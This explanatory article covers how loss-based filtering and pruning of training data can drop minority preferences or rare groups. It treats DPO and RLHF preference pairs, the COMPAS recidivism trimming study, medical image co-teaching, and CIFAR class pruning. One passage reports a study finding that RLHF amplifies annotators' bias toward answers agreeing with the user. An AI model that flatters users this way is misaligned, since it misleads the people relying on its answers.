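# When training ignores the examples a model gets wrong: which human preferences are lost

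## How preference training works, and why an example can have a high loss

Preference training is a stage in making a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents can write fluently, but it will also repeat the errors and bad advice in those documents. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the ones people choose. The prompt, its two answers and the recorded choice make up a preference pair, and a person who makes this choice is an annotator. The best-known version of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

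Annotators often disagree, but developers usually pool everyone's choices and train a single model on them, so the model predicts some choices well and others badly. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the recorded choice in each pair, and it rises as the model gives that choice a lower probability. Several training methods use the loss, or something close to it, to reduce or remove the influence of some pairs. The rationale is that a choice the model still cannot predict, after training on thousands of others, is probably a mistake. Some of these choices are mistakes, but others may be correct judgments on hard questions or the honest opinions of people in the minority.

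### From choices to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure in three phases. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect annotators' choices, and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

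The link between choices and scores is an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model every answer has a score r, and the chance that someone prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. To fit a reward model, developers adjust it until the total loss over all pairs is as small as possible, with the loss on each pair being

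loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. Answer A advises refusing, and answer B advises lending only as much as the user can afford never to see again. Of 100 annotators, 70 choose A and 30 choose B. No single gap between the two scores fits every annotator's choice, but the total loss is smallest when the predicted probability of A equals the share of people who chose it, 0.7, which requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the best fit recovers the true scores if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the data reflect the true proportions. Pooling the annotators' choices therefore does not by itself erase the minority's preference, because a well-trained reward model still reflects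 the 30% share that chose B.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, with more than two answers, the best-fitting scores rank them as a Borda count would. A Borda count is a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. One score per answer cannot represent a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model's ranking will contradict at least one of those majorities, so even a majority preference can be hard to model.

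### Training the language model directly

In the last phase of RLHF, developers train the model to maximise the score minus a penalty. The penalty is β, called the KL strength, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before this phase. In the optimal solution, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability for it times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

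Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around. If scores determine the best model, then a model's probabilities also imply scores, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. The implied score of an answer is β ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability the model now gives that answer and π₀ the probability the reference model gave it. (There is a further term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one takes a gap.) Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss gives Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

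DPO loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

Each training step follows the gradient of this loss. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount proportional to

σ(score of rejected − score of chosen)

This factor is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. A pair that the model predicts with probability 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05. A badly misranked pair, where the rejected answer scores far above the chosen one, might get 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the factor can make a model degenerate. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, 0.5, and the same loss, 0.693, because the model and its reference are identical. Losses differ only after training begins.

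In the lending example, where the fitted probability is 0.7, the factor gives each choice of A a weight of 0.3 and each choice of B a weight of 0.7. The 70 choices of A and the 30 choices of B therefore have the same total weight, 21. They push the fit in opposite directions, so it settles at 0.7. The heavier weight on misranked pairs keeps the prediction at the annotators' actual proportion. If the 30 choices of B had half as much influence, the fit would move to 70/85, or 82%. Some newer methods, including *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), deliberately give misranked pairs less weight.

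### Three causes of a high loss

When the model predicts A with probability 0.7, each choice of A has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and each choice of B has a loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.204. Any cutoff between those two numbers deletes all 30 choices of B and none of A. Deleting every misranked pair is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.693, so it removes the same 30 choices, as does dropping the 30% of examples with the highest loss. In the remaining data, all 70 people prefer A. If developers train on it again, no finite gap minimises the loss, and the predicted probability of A keeps rising toward 1 for as long as they continue.

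Whether this is a repair or a loss depends on why those 30 people chose B.

One possibility is label noise, meaning slips, careless clicks and other choices that the annotator would take back on reflection. Suppose all 100 annotators prefer A, but 60 of them clicked at random without reading. The 40 who read choose A, and so do half of the other 60, which gives 70 choices for A and 30 for B, as in the data above. In this case the cutoff only helps.

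An example can also have a high loss because it is difficult for the model. Suppose the prompt is a tax question, and one answer relies on a repealed rule, which expert annotators noticed but the model could not. The label is correct, and deleting the pair removes what the model had yet to learn. Difficulty depends on the model, and a larger one might predict the same choice easily. It also depends on where training begins. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO rarely reverses the order of two answers when the reference model already gave the rejected one the higher probability.

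The remaining possibility is a minority preference. The 30 people who chose B read both answers and would choose B again. There is nothing wrong with the labels or the model. Even a perfect model, if given only the prompt and no information about who is asking, has a loss of 1.204 on each of these choices. It cannot lower that loss without raising the loss on the other 70, so more training or a bigger model would not help.

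A label has the same loss whether the annotator misclicked or chose that response because they once lent money to a brother and were glad of it. Researchers differ on what disagreement between annotators means. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a 37% rate of disagreement between raters for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and mentions a view that much of it is random noise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites studies as evidence that models mispredict minority annotators even where they capture the majority well, and that the disagreement reflects real differences in preference. Each view could be right about some pairs.

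Even when people choose sincerely, a forced choice between two answers doesn't show whether they also found the other one acceptable. In the data behind *Hidden Consensus* (2026), people commonly found several answers to a prompt acceptable, and keeping only the majority's winner discarded other answers that most of them would have accepted. Similarly, some of the 30 who chose B may have thought A was good advice too.

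In a preference dataset, a single label with a high loss can come from a contested question or a merely rare one, and the difference matters. Many people have relatives who borrow money, and they disagree about what to do. Few people ask how a small religious community arranges a particular funeral rite, and those who know might agree entirely. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's choice as evidence that everyone would choose the same way. They noted in 2024 that most datasets had either one rater per pair or only the combined result of several, so nobody can see a 70/30 split on any given pair. Instead, there are a hundred similar prompts with one choice each, and the model pools those choices as it generalises from one prompt to the next.

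A rare question has hardly any labels to pool, so the model's prediction comes from its training on other subjects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers that mixed the majority opinions of two demographic groups in known proportions, then tested them on questions left out of training. The models' answers to these questions also shifted toward whichever group was more common in training, though less than their answers to the questions they had trained on. If the funeral question follows that pattern, the model will lean toward what a larger group would say, and the one informed label will look like an outlier. Deleting that label may remove all the evidence there was on the question, whereas deleting one from a contested question changes the proportion of labels on each side.

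### What ordinary training already does to a minority

It would be wrong to blame filtering for everything that happens to the 30, because training on the full dataset also favours the 70.

The reward model has fitted a gap of 0.847 between A and B. The final phase then multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e^(0.847/β), which is about 4,800 when β is 0.1. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A 99.98% of the time. Chen and colleagues express the same factor in terms of the annotators, as (share for A / share for B)^(1/β), which here is (7/3)^10. The result holds for DPO as well as RLHF. The DPO loss multiplies every log-ratio by 0.1, so a model has to shift its odds 4,800-fold from the reference model's before the preference for A implied by the loss reaches 70%.

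Slocum and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows the formula's results for three splits, assuming the reference model gives both responses equal probability.

| Annotators' split | Majority answer, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Xiao and colleagues call this kind of outcome preference collapse, meaning that the trained model almost ignores a preference held by a sizeable minority, even when the reward model has recorded it perfectly. The 4,800-fold effect appears only in their appendix, and their main argument is about the reference model. With β at 1, the trained odds are the reward model's odds times the reference model's odds, so a lopsided reference model can outweigh the reward model. If the reference model gave A only 1%, the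 trained model would give A about 2.3%, and the majority's preference would nearly disappear. Their experiments suggest that such starting points are common. They sampled two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two openly available models, and found that the reference probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, while the reward model's were spread much more evenly. They suspect that answer length is the cause, since a long answer's probability is the product of more word probabilities, which makes it far less likely than a short one.

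Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many answers. In theory, the model then matches the reward model's proportions exactly. In practice, the plain version made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, so they had to limit the bonus to answers to which the reference model already gave reasonably high probability. With that restriction, a measure of the mismatch between model and reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. They caution that real reward models tend to overfit their data, and that a β other than 1 may partly correct the scores, in which case it would distort the result fairly little.

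The KL penalty seems to limit concentration rather than cause it, but at the usual strengths it falls far short of preserving a 70/30 split. Rafailov and colleagues described it as a protection against collapse onto a single high-scoring answer, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best solution does too. In the lending example, B keeps about one chance in 4,800, though a user would be unlikely ever to see it. Removing the penalty would make concentration worse, since Xiao and colleagues show that a model trained on the score alone turns even a 51/49 split into 100/0. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts that developers can set independently, one rewarding variety and the other closeness to the reference model. One setting makes the model match the population's proportions,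 apart from the reference model's own leanings, but their models performed best somewhere between that and standard training. They suspect noise is one reason, because leaning toward the majority works like a vote when the variation is random error. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes a more qualified claim, that whether the best solution is more concentrated than people's own answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the human target, and that a trained model can also miss that solution for lack of data.

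Real training falls well short of the perfect training that the formula describes. Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B-DPO, a model trained with DPO, gave the answer annotators preferred a higher probability than the one they rejected for 42% of pairs, where perfect optimisation would typically have reached 99%. The reference odds explain some of the difficulty. If the reference model made the rejected answer 10,000 times likelier, shifting the odds 4,800-fold toward the preferred answer would still leave the rejected one about twice as likely.

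The most direct evidence on amplification comes from Liu, Xu and their co-authors, who built training sets of opinions in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the data, in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three models using five different sequences of methods. On the questions covered in training, every sequence produced models whose answers were more lopsided than their training data. Supervised fine-tuning alone and the sequences ending in DPO amplified most. Those ending in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, amplified least, and models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the proportions in the data. Supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty and hence no exponent of 1/β, so something other than the formula must explain its amplification.

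Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training can also amplify a small bias among annotators toward answers that agree with the user, in the same way that it amplifies opinions. Amplification isn't always harmful. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time. Answering A 99.98% of the time is fine if the 30 choices of B were mistakes, but hard to defend if they were carefully considered advice about a family.

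Deletion also removes B permanently. While the 30 choices remain in the data, the reward model represents a preference of 70%, and a developer can bring B back by raising β or changing the penalty. Once a cutoff removes them, the 70% cannot be recovered from the data. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied the effects of such one-sided data by training models toward one side of everyday dilemmas about cultural values, such as individual choice against the wishes of the group. The models soon chose that side by default. With more training, they also lost the ability to answer from the other side when explicitly asked to, and mostly could no longer identify which answer the other side would give. A little further training on identifying answers restored both abilities from near zero to over 90%, but it needed examples of both sides.

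A fair test of a filtering method therefore compares a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on all the data. Comparing the first model with the annotators would count amplification that happens even without filtering as an effect of the filter.

### Measuring whose pairs a filter drops

The removal ratio shows whether a filter affects one group of people more than others. It is the share of the group's pairs that the filter drops, divided by the share of all pairs that it drops. A ratio of 1 means the group loses pairs at the average rate.

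Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 800 from annotators in group A and 200 from annotators in group B. The groups are defined by who the annotators are, regardless of which answers they chose. A filter drops half of all pairs but 70% of group B's, so group B's removal ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Group B loses 140 pairs and keeps 60, and its share of the data falls from 20% to 12%. Group A loses 360 of its 800 pairs, or 45%, so its removal ratio is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

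The ratio's maximum depends on how much data the filter drops. If the filter drops half the data, the maximum is 2, because a group that loses all its pairs loses them at twice the average rate. If it drops a tenth, the maximum is 10. A ratio of 1.4 is therefore more severe under the first filter, where it means a group lost 70% of its pairs, than under the second, where it means the group lost 14%.

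## Removing high-loss records from a criminal recidivism dataset

Researchers were deleting high-loss examples from other kinds of training data before anyone filtered preference pairs. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) did this with records from COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. When they dropped the records that their own model predicted worst, the model became more accurate, but its predictions for men and women became less equal.

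### Why a low loss came to suggest a correct label

A large neural network can memorise all its training data, including mislabelled examples, but it first learns patterns that many examples share. A mislabelled example contradicts those patterns, so the network has to memorise it separately, which takes longer. Mislabelled examples therefore tend to have a high loss early in training.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, observed in four settings that models were more accurate early in training on the examples with correct labels. In one setting, they randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Such mistakes are worth removing because they can lower accuracy, which fell from over 90% to about 70% when 30% of the photographs in each category had the wrong label (automobiles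 labelled as airplanes, for example).

Loss becomes less useful for finding wrong labels as the network memorises them. In an experiment in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025), also with 40% label noise, a score for how well the loss picked out correct labels fell from 0.49 after 10 passes through the data to 0.29 after 60.

The statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984 that a regression could be fitted to only the points that lie closest to it. Shen and Sanghavi applied the same idea to neural networks. If a dataset has n examples and developers want to keep a fraction α of them, the trimmed-loss objective is

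minimise, over θ and S, the sum of lossᵢ(θ) for all i in S, where S contains αn examples

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and S for the set of examples to keep. Trying every possible S would take too long, so Shen and Sanghavi alternate between selecting the αn examples with the lowest loss under the current model and training on those examples. An example dropped in one round can return in the next if the new model predicts it better.

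Self-paced learning looks different but can make the same selection. Its basic objective is

minimise, over θ and v, the sum of vᵢ(lossᵢ(θ) − λ) for all i, where each vᵢ is 0 or 1

Setting vᵢ to 1 keeps example i and adds its loss minus λ to the total. For a given model, keeping only the examples with losses below λ therefore minimizes the total. If 900 of 1,000 examples have losses below λ, they are the 900 with the lowest losses, so trimming with α = 0.9 keeps the same examples. Developers normally raise λ during training until every example is included. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) classifies self-paced learning as a kind of curriculum learning, which goes from easy examples to hard ones and, in its original definition, ends with the full dataset. If λ never rises, some hard examples may be permanently excluded.

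### The COMPAS experiment

The news organisation ProPublica published the COMPAS data in 2016. Roh and colleagues used 5,278 records, each labelled with whether the person reoffended, and chose gender as the sensitive attribute. Their model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability with the function σ.

The records fall into four sets by label and gender. The smallest set contained people labeled as reoffending whose gender was coded as 1. They were presumably women, since most people in the data are men. This set also had the highest loss in every pass through the data, so trimming at any stage would affect it most.

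To simulate label noise, Roh and colleagues flipped some of the training labels, choosing flips that would do the most damage to accuracy. They told the trimming method what fraction of labels was correct, ran each experiment five times, and tested the models on records with unflipped labels. They measured fairness in two ways:

- Equalized odds holds if the model is equally likely to predict reoffending for men and women who did reoffend, and also for men and women who did not.
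- Demographic parity holds if the model predicts reoffending equally often for men and women, whatever they went on to do.

If men in the data reoffend more often than women, a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. For each measure, the disparity is the largest gap between one group's rate and the rate for everyone:

equalized-odds disparity = max |P(predicted to reoffend | gender, outcome) − P(predicted to reoffend | outcome)|

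demographic-parity disparity = max |P(predicted to reoffend | gender) − P(predicted to reoffend)|

For example, if a model flags 60% of all reoffenders but only 45% of female reoffenders, its equalized-odds disparity is at least 0.15.

With 10% of labels flipped, trimming raised accuracy from 0.503 to 0.536. It also raised the equalized-odds disparity from 0.123 to 0.145 and the demographic-parity disparity from 0.093 to 0.094. Roh and colleagues repeated the comparison at several rates of flipping and report that trimming helped accuracy more as noise increased, while both fairness measures got worse.

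The effects are small and the model is poor. An accuracy of 0.503 is hardly better than a coin toss, the change in demographic parity is negligible, and the change in equalized odds is about the size of the variation between runs of the untrimmed model (±0.021). Other tests gave mixed results. On AdultCensus, a set of 43,131 records about income, trimming raised the equalized-odds disparity from 0.070 to 0.087, again within the variation between runs. Trimming lowered the disparity from 0.557 to 0.424 on synthetic data, and from 0.668 to 0.573 on COMPAS when the flipped labels all belonged to one group. The COMPAS result makes sense, because mistakes concentrated in one group cause unfairness and trimming removes some of them. The experiment shows that trimming can make a model less fair while making it more accurate, but not that this is the usual result.

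Some researchers do the opposite and give high-loss examples more weight, because they take a high loss as a sign of a neglected group. However, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) notes that bad data planted by an adversary can easily resemble such a group.

### Trimming with quotas

Roh and colleagues' fix keeps the lowest-loss records but limits each gender's share of the kept records with a given label. After every pass through the data, the method raises the limit for the gender the model predicts worse for that label. Finding the best selection under all the limits is computationally very hard, so the method goes through the records from lowest loss to highest and keeps each one that doesn't break a limit. If a group has too few records to fill its share, those records get extra weight in training.

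The repair combines quotas and weights, and Roh and colleagues also tested each alone. The table gives their COMPAS results with 10% of labels flipped. Where there are two accuracies, the first is for the model tuned for equalized odds and the second is for the model tuned for demographic parity.

| Training method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds disparity | Demographic-parity disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
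| All records | 0.503 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| Trimming | 0.536 | 0.145 | 0.094 |
| Trimming with quotas | 0.531 / 0.529 | 0.152 | 0.058 |
| Trimming with weights | 0.520 / 0.520 | 0.110 | 0.073 |
| Trimming with both | 0.521 / 0.544 | 0.044 | 0.025 |

Quotas alone did not improve equalized odds on this dataset. Quotas combined with weights cut the disparity to about a third of what it was without any trimming, and kept accuracy above that of ordinary training. An earlier method by the same researchers, which uses a small set of records known to be correct, raised accuracy more. It reached an accuracy of 0.620 with an equalized-odds disparity of 0.074, but its accuracy fell to 0.502 when the extra records were as noisy as the rest.

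The repair requires knowing everyone's gender, and preference datasets often include little information about their annotators. Even with that information, a quota preserves a group's share of the data but doesn't protect the opinions in it. Suppose the 100 annotators who advised on lending to a brother were 50 women and 50 men, and 15 of each chose the minority answer, B. Trimming 30% of the choices with equal quotas for men and women would still delete every choice of B.

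Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed a fix that needs no group labels. They point out that an example can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because it belongs to an underrepresented group that the method has not yet selected. Their method averages each example's loss over several rounds and subtracts a larger amount for examples it has rarely used, so that those examples are occasionally selected. If the loss then falls, the example was probably correctly labeled but unfamiliar. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) similarly uses the trend in the model's predictions over time to keep correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn.

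This could help with the rare question about a religious community's funeral rite, where the model could learn something consistent from a few informed labels. It would do little for the lending question, where the model can't lower the loss on B's choices without raising it on A's.

### One cutoff for different classes

Gender and label together defined the smallest COMPAS set, and losses on examples with different labels are hard to compare. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out when a low loss indicates a correct label. They assume that every example has one true class, and that the chance of each labelling mistake depends only on that class. The best-fitting model then gives each label a probability equal to how often examples of that class receive it. If 80% of cats have the label "cat", each cat with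 that label has a loss of −ln 0.8.

They prove that, among examples with the same label, the correctly labelled ones have a lower loss than the mislabelled ones. The proof assumes that, for every class, the correct label is more common than any single type of mistake into or out of that class. It doesn't cover comparisons between examples with different labels. Suppose 45% of cat photographs are labelled "dog" and the rest "cat", while 40% of fox photographs are labelled "fox" and the others are split equally between "cat" and "dog". Dog photographs nearly always have the right label. A cat labelled "dog" has a loss of −ln 0.45 = 0.80, and a correctly labelled fox has a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Any single cutoff that removes the mislabelled cats therefore also removes every correctly labelled fox.

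Gui and colleagues therefore rank examples separately within each label. On CIFAR-10, when labeling mistakes were confined to certain similar classes, this raised the share of correct labels among the kept examples from 92% to 95% at the highest noise level they tried. It made almost no difference when mistakes were spread evenly over all classes.

Using a single loss cutoff for every class can do much more harm when some classes are rare. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested co-teaching on about 7,000 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, with 20% of the labels changed. Co-teaching is a popular form of small-loss selection in which two networks train together and each picks low-loss examples for the other. It soon discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was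 zero. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 80% for ordinary training.

With half the labels changed, co-teaching was more accurate overall than ordinary training (66% versus 55%) but worse on most classes other than the largest. The overall figure alone would have made the filter look like a success. Ma and colleagues also used eye photographs that community health workers had graded for diabetic damage, so the label errors came from real annotators. On these photographs, co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe of the five grades. Separate cutoffs for each class, together with two other changes, raised the accuracy of a related selection method on the same photographs from 45% to 57%.

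### Whose records later filters removed

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes small-loss selection as widely adopted. The closest follow-up to the COMPAS case, Boddupalli's *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), also uses records of what people did. Boddupalli applied a filter to about 1.3 million loans from LendingClub, an American lending company. The filter treats a default as label noise if the model gave it less than a 15% chance, but all the defaults were real. It discarded 2.40% of defaults by people earning over $100,000 and 0.38% of those by people earning under $50,000. It discarded 1.02% of defaults overall, so the removal ratios were about 2.4 and 0.4.

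The richest group lost the most here. High earners seldom look like bad risks, so one who defaults looks like a mistake. The difference is small in absolute terms and depends on the cutoff, and Boddupalli did not retrain a model on the filtered loans. Still, it shows that a loss-based filter removes people whose outcomes are unusual for people like them, who are not necessarily disadvantaged.

Filtering also doesn't always improve accuracy. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested it on the task of predicting which of 870,514 apps would disappear from Google's app store. Results were measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks an app that disappeared above one that stayed. Dropping the 7,598 apps that three error detectors all flagged left AUC almost unchanged at about 0.79. Dropping a larger group that one detector flagged lowered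 AUC by 0.023, because that group included useful examples. The test labels also contained mistakes, which may hide some of the benefit of cleaning.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) finds that if a disadvantaged group's labels have even a fairly weak systematic bias, a model can be fairer when trained without that group's records. This could matter for COMPAS, since its records contain only the reoffending that police detected, and police may watch some people more closely than others. But trimming is a poor remedy, because the model learns the pattern in systematically biased labels early and gives those labels a low loss.

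### From recorded outcomes to preferences

Roh and colleagues knew which COMPAS labels were wrong because they had flipped them. Each label concerned an event that either had or hadn't happened. When 30 people prefer B, there may be no such fact that could make their labels wrong.

Even the COMPAS data break the assumption in Gui and colleagues' proof that each input has one true label. Of two defendants with the same age, charge and criminal history, one can reoffend while the other does not. Both labels are then correct, and the less common outcome has the higher loss. Similarly, two annotators can answer the lending question differently, with both labels correct and the less common answer having the higher loss.

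Shen and Sanghavi proved a result for linear regression on data of this kind, where several populations each follow their own rule. If the fraction kept is smaller than one population's share, and the model starts close enough to that population's rule, trimming brings it closer. They presented this as a way to recover one rule from a mixture. The objective does not depend on which population is right. If preferences behaved similarly, with a 70/30 split, a developer who started from a model trained on everyone and kept 60% of the data would probably end up with the majority's rule, while one who started near the minority's rule and kept 25% could end up with the minority's.

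Several teams have since applied small-loss selection to preference pairs. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) train two reward models that select low-loss pairs for each other. They call pairs robust if their loss is low, non-robust if it is high, and ambiguous if it fluctuates. The model predicts the ambiguous pairs little better than chance. Although they found that people struggle to choose between the answers in many ambiguous pairs, they count these pairs as noise, along with the non-robust ones. On the HH-RLHF dataset, with no labels flipped, their method raised accuracy on held-out choices from 68.1% to 72.4% and the score on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, from 66.5% to 77.6%.

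These gains are substantial, and they suggest that many of the dropped pairs weren't useful for training. But accuracy on preference pairs only measures whether the preferred answer gets the higher score. A reward model that gives A a probability of 0.7 and one that gives it 0.99 both get 70 of the 100 lending choices right, so the test can't detect whether a filter has erased the other 30. Experiments with artificial flips have a similar limitation. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), for instance, treats the original labels as the truth, flips some of them, and measures how well each method copes. Co-teaching does slightly better than ordinary training in that comparison, but the result is little evidence about the sincere disagreements it may have dropped.

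The best evidence that misranked pairs are often mistakes comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which keeps a pair if two strong reward models agree with its label and otherwise reverses the label. People who checked the reversals agreed with 92% of them. If most of the reversed pairs had been 70/30 splits labeled with the minority's choice, agreement would have been nearer 70%, so most of the original labels were probably wrong, or at least very unpopular. The result depended heavily on the reward models used. When one ordinary reward model replaced the two strong ones, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals.

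*Preference VLM* (2025), on training agents from comparisons of their behaviour, is more cautious and sends doubtful pairs to people for review. When the choice is a matter of opinion, a new reviewer would most likely share the majority's view and could mistake a sincere choice of B for an error, while the original annotator could say whether it was a slip.

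## Pruning image datasets and the classes that disappear

Data pruning scores each example in a dataset and deletes some of them based on the scores, usually to reduce the computation needed for training. Trimmed loss deletes the examples a model predicts worst, but most pruning methods delete easy examples first, because a network learns little from another clear photograph of an orange after it has seen hundreds. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested how five pruning methods affect individual image classes. One of the methods with the best average accuracy deleted some classes entirely.

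### How a preliminary model scores an image

Developers first train a preliminary model on the whole dataset and use it to score every image. They rank the images together, whatever their class, delete those with the lowest scores, and train the final model from scratch on the rest. Four of the methods differ mainly in the score:

- EL2N is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the label, early in training. Suppose there are three classes and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the label is the first class, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.37. If it is the second, the distance is 1.07.
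- GraNd is the size of the loss gradient for one image, or how hard that image pushes on the model's parameters. EL2N is a cheaper approximation of it.
- Forgetting counts how often the model classifies an image correctly and later gets it wrong.
- Dynamic Uncertainty measures how much the probability of the label varies during training. It takes the standard deviation over a window of several passes through the data, then averages over all such windows.

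EL2N and GraNd keep the images with the largest errors, including mislabelled ones. Dynamic Uncertainty instead keeps the images whose predicted probability for their label varies most during training. Over a window of ten passes, a probability that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.32, while one that stays at 0.99 or at 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0. The method therefore deletes images that the model never learns along with those it learns at once.

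The pruning method in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) discards images that a model can't learn, because the researchers expected many of them to be mislabelled. Deleting a quarter of ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, barely changed accuracy (79.54%, against 79.58% with all the data). Many of the hard images they deleted did look mislabelled. One showed a cowboy boot but was labelled "buckle", although the photograph also contained a small black buckle.

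Theory offers some support for deleting such images. In a mathematical model with noisy labels, *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) shows that a classifier can become more accurate if its training data leave out the examples an earlier classifier got wrong. But both this result and the ImageNet one concern overall accuracy.

### What the average conceals

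CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training photographs each. Vysogorets and colleagues trained VGG-19, a standard image network, on the full training set. Its average accuracy was 70.0%, and its accuracy on the worst class was 35.8%.

Dynamic Uncertainty arguably had the best average accuracy of the pruning methods with this network, but it did very badly on the worst class. When it kept 10% of the data, some classes had no images left, so the final model could not learn them. Under heavy pruning, it removed the most images from the classes on which the full-data model had been least accurate. Vysogorets and colleagues suggest that it sacrifices accuracy on hard classes to preserve it on easier ones, and they also found a high average and a poor worst class on ImageNet. The score may explain this, because a hard class probably has more images whose probability stays low throughout training.

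Average accuracy is a poor guide here because each class counts for only 1% of it. If the model's accuracy on its worst class fell from 35.8% to zero, the average would fall by 0.36 percentage points. The removal ratio is little better, since it cannot exceed 1.11 when a method deletes 90% of the data. The share of each class that survives is a more useful measure.

The other scores tended to delete more from easy classes instead. The table gives results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, with average accuracy before the slash and worst-class accuracy after it. The last row shows the fix Vysogorets and colleagues propose, which sets a quota for each class and prunes at random within each class.

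| Method | 80% of data kept | 50% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 68.2 / 33.0 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 |
| GraNd | 69.3 / 39.0 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 |
| Forgetting | 69.4 / 33.3 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 56.1 / 26.3 |
| Class quotas, random within class | 68.0 / 40.3 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 |

Light pruning with GraNd raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 39.0%. This is weak evidence by itself, since the gain amounts to one or two of the about 50 test photographs in each class. But Vysogorets and colleagues also cite *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (Pote and colleagues, 2023), which found that weak classes improved when EL2N deleted 10–20% of the data. So pruning by difficulty can improve accuracy on a model's weakest classes, at least when it removes only a little data.

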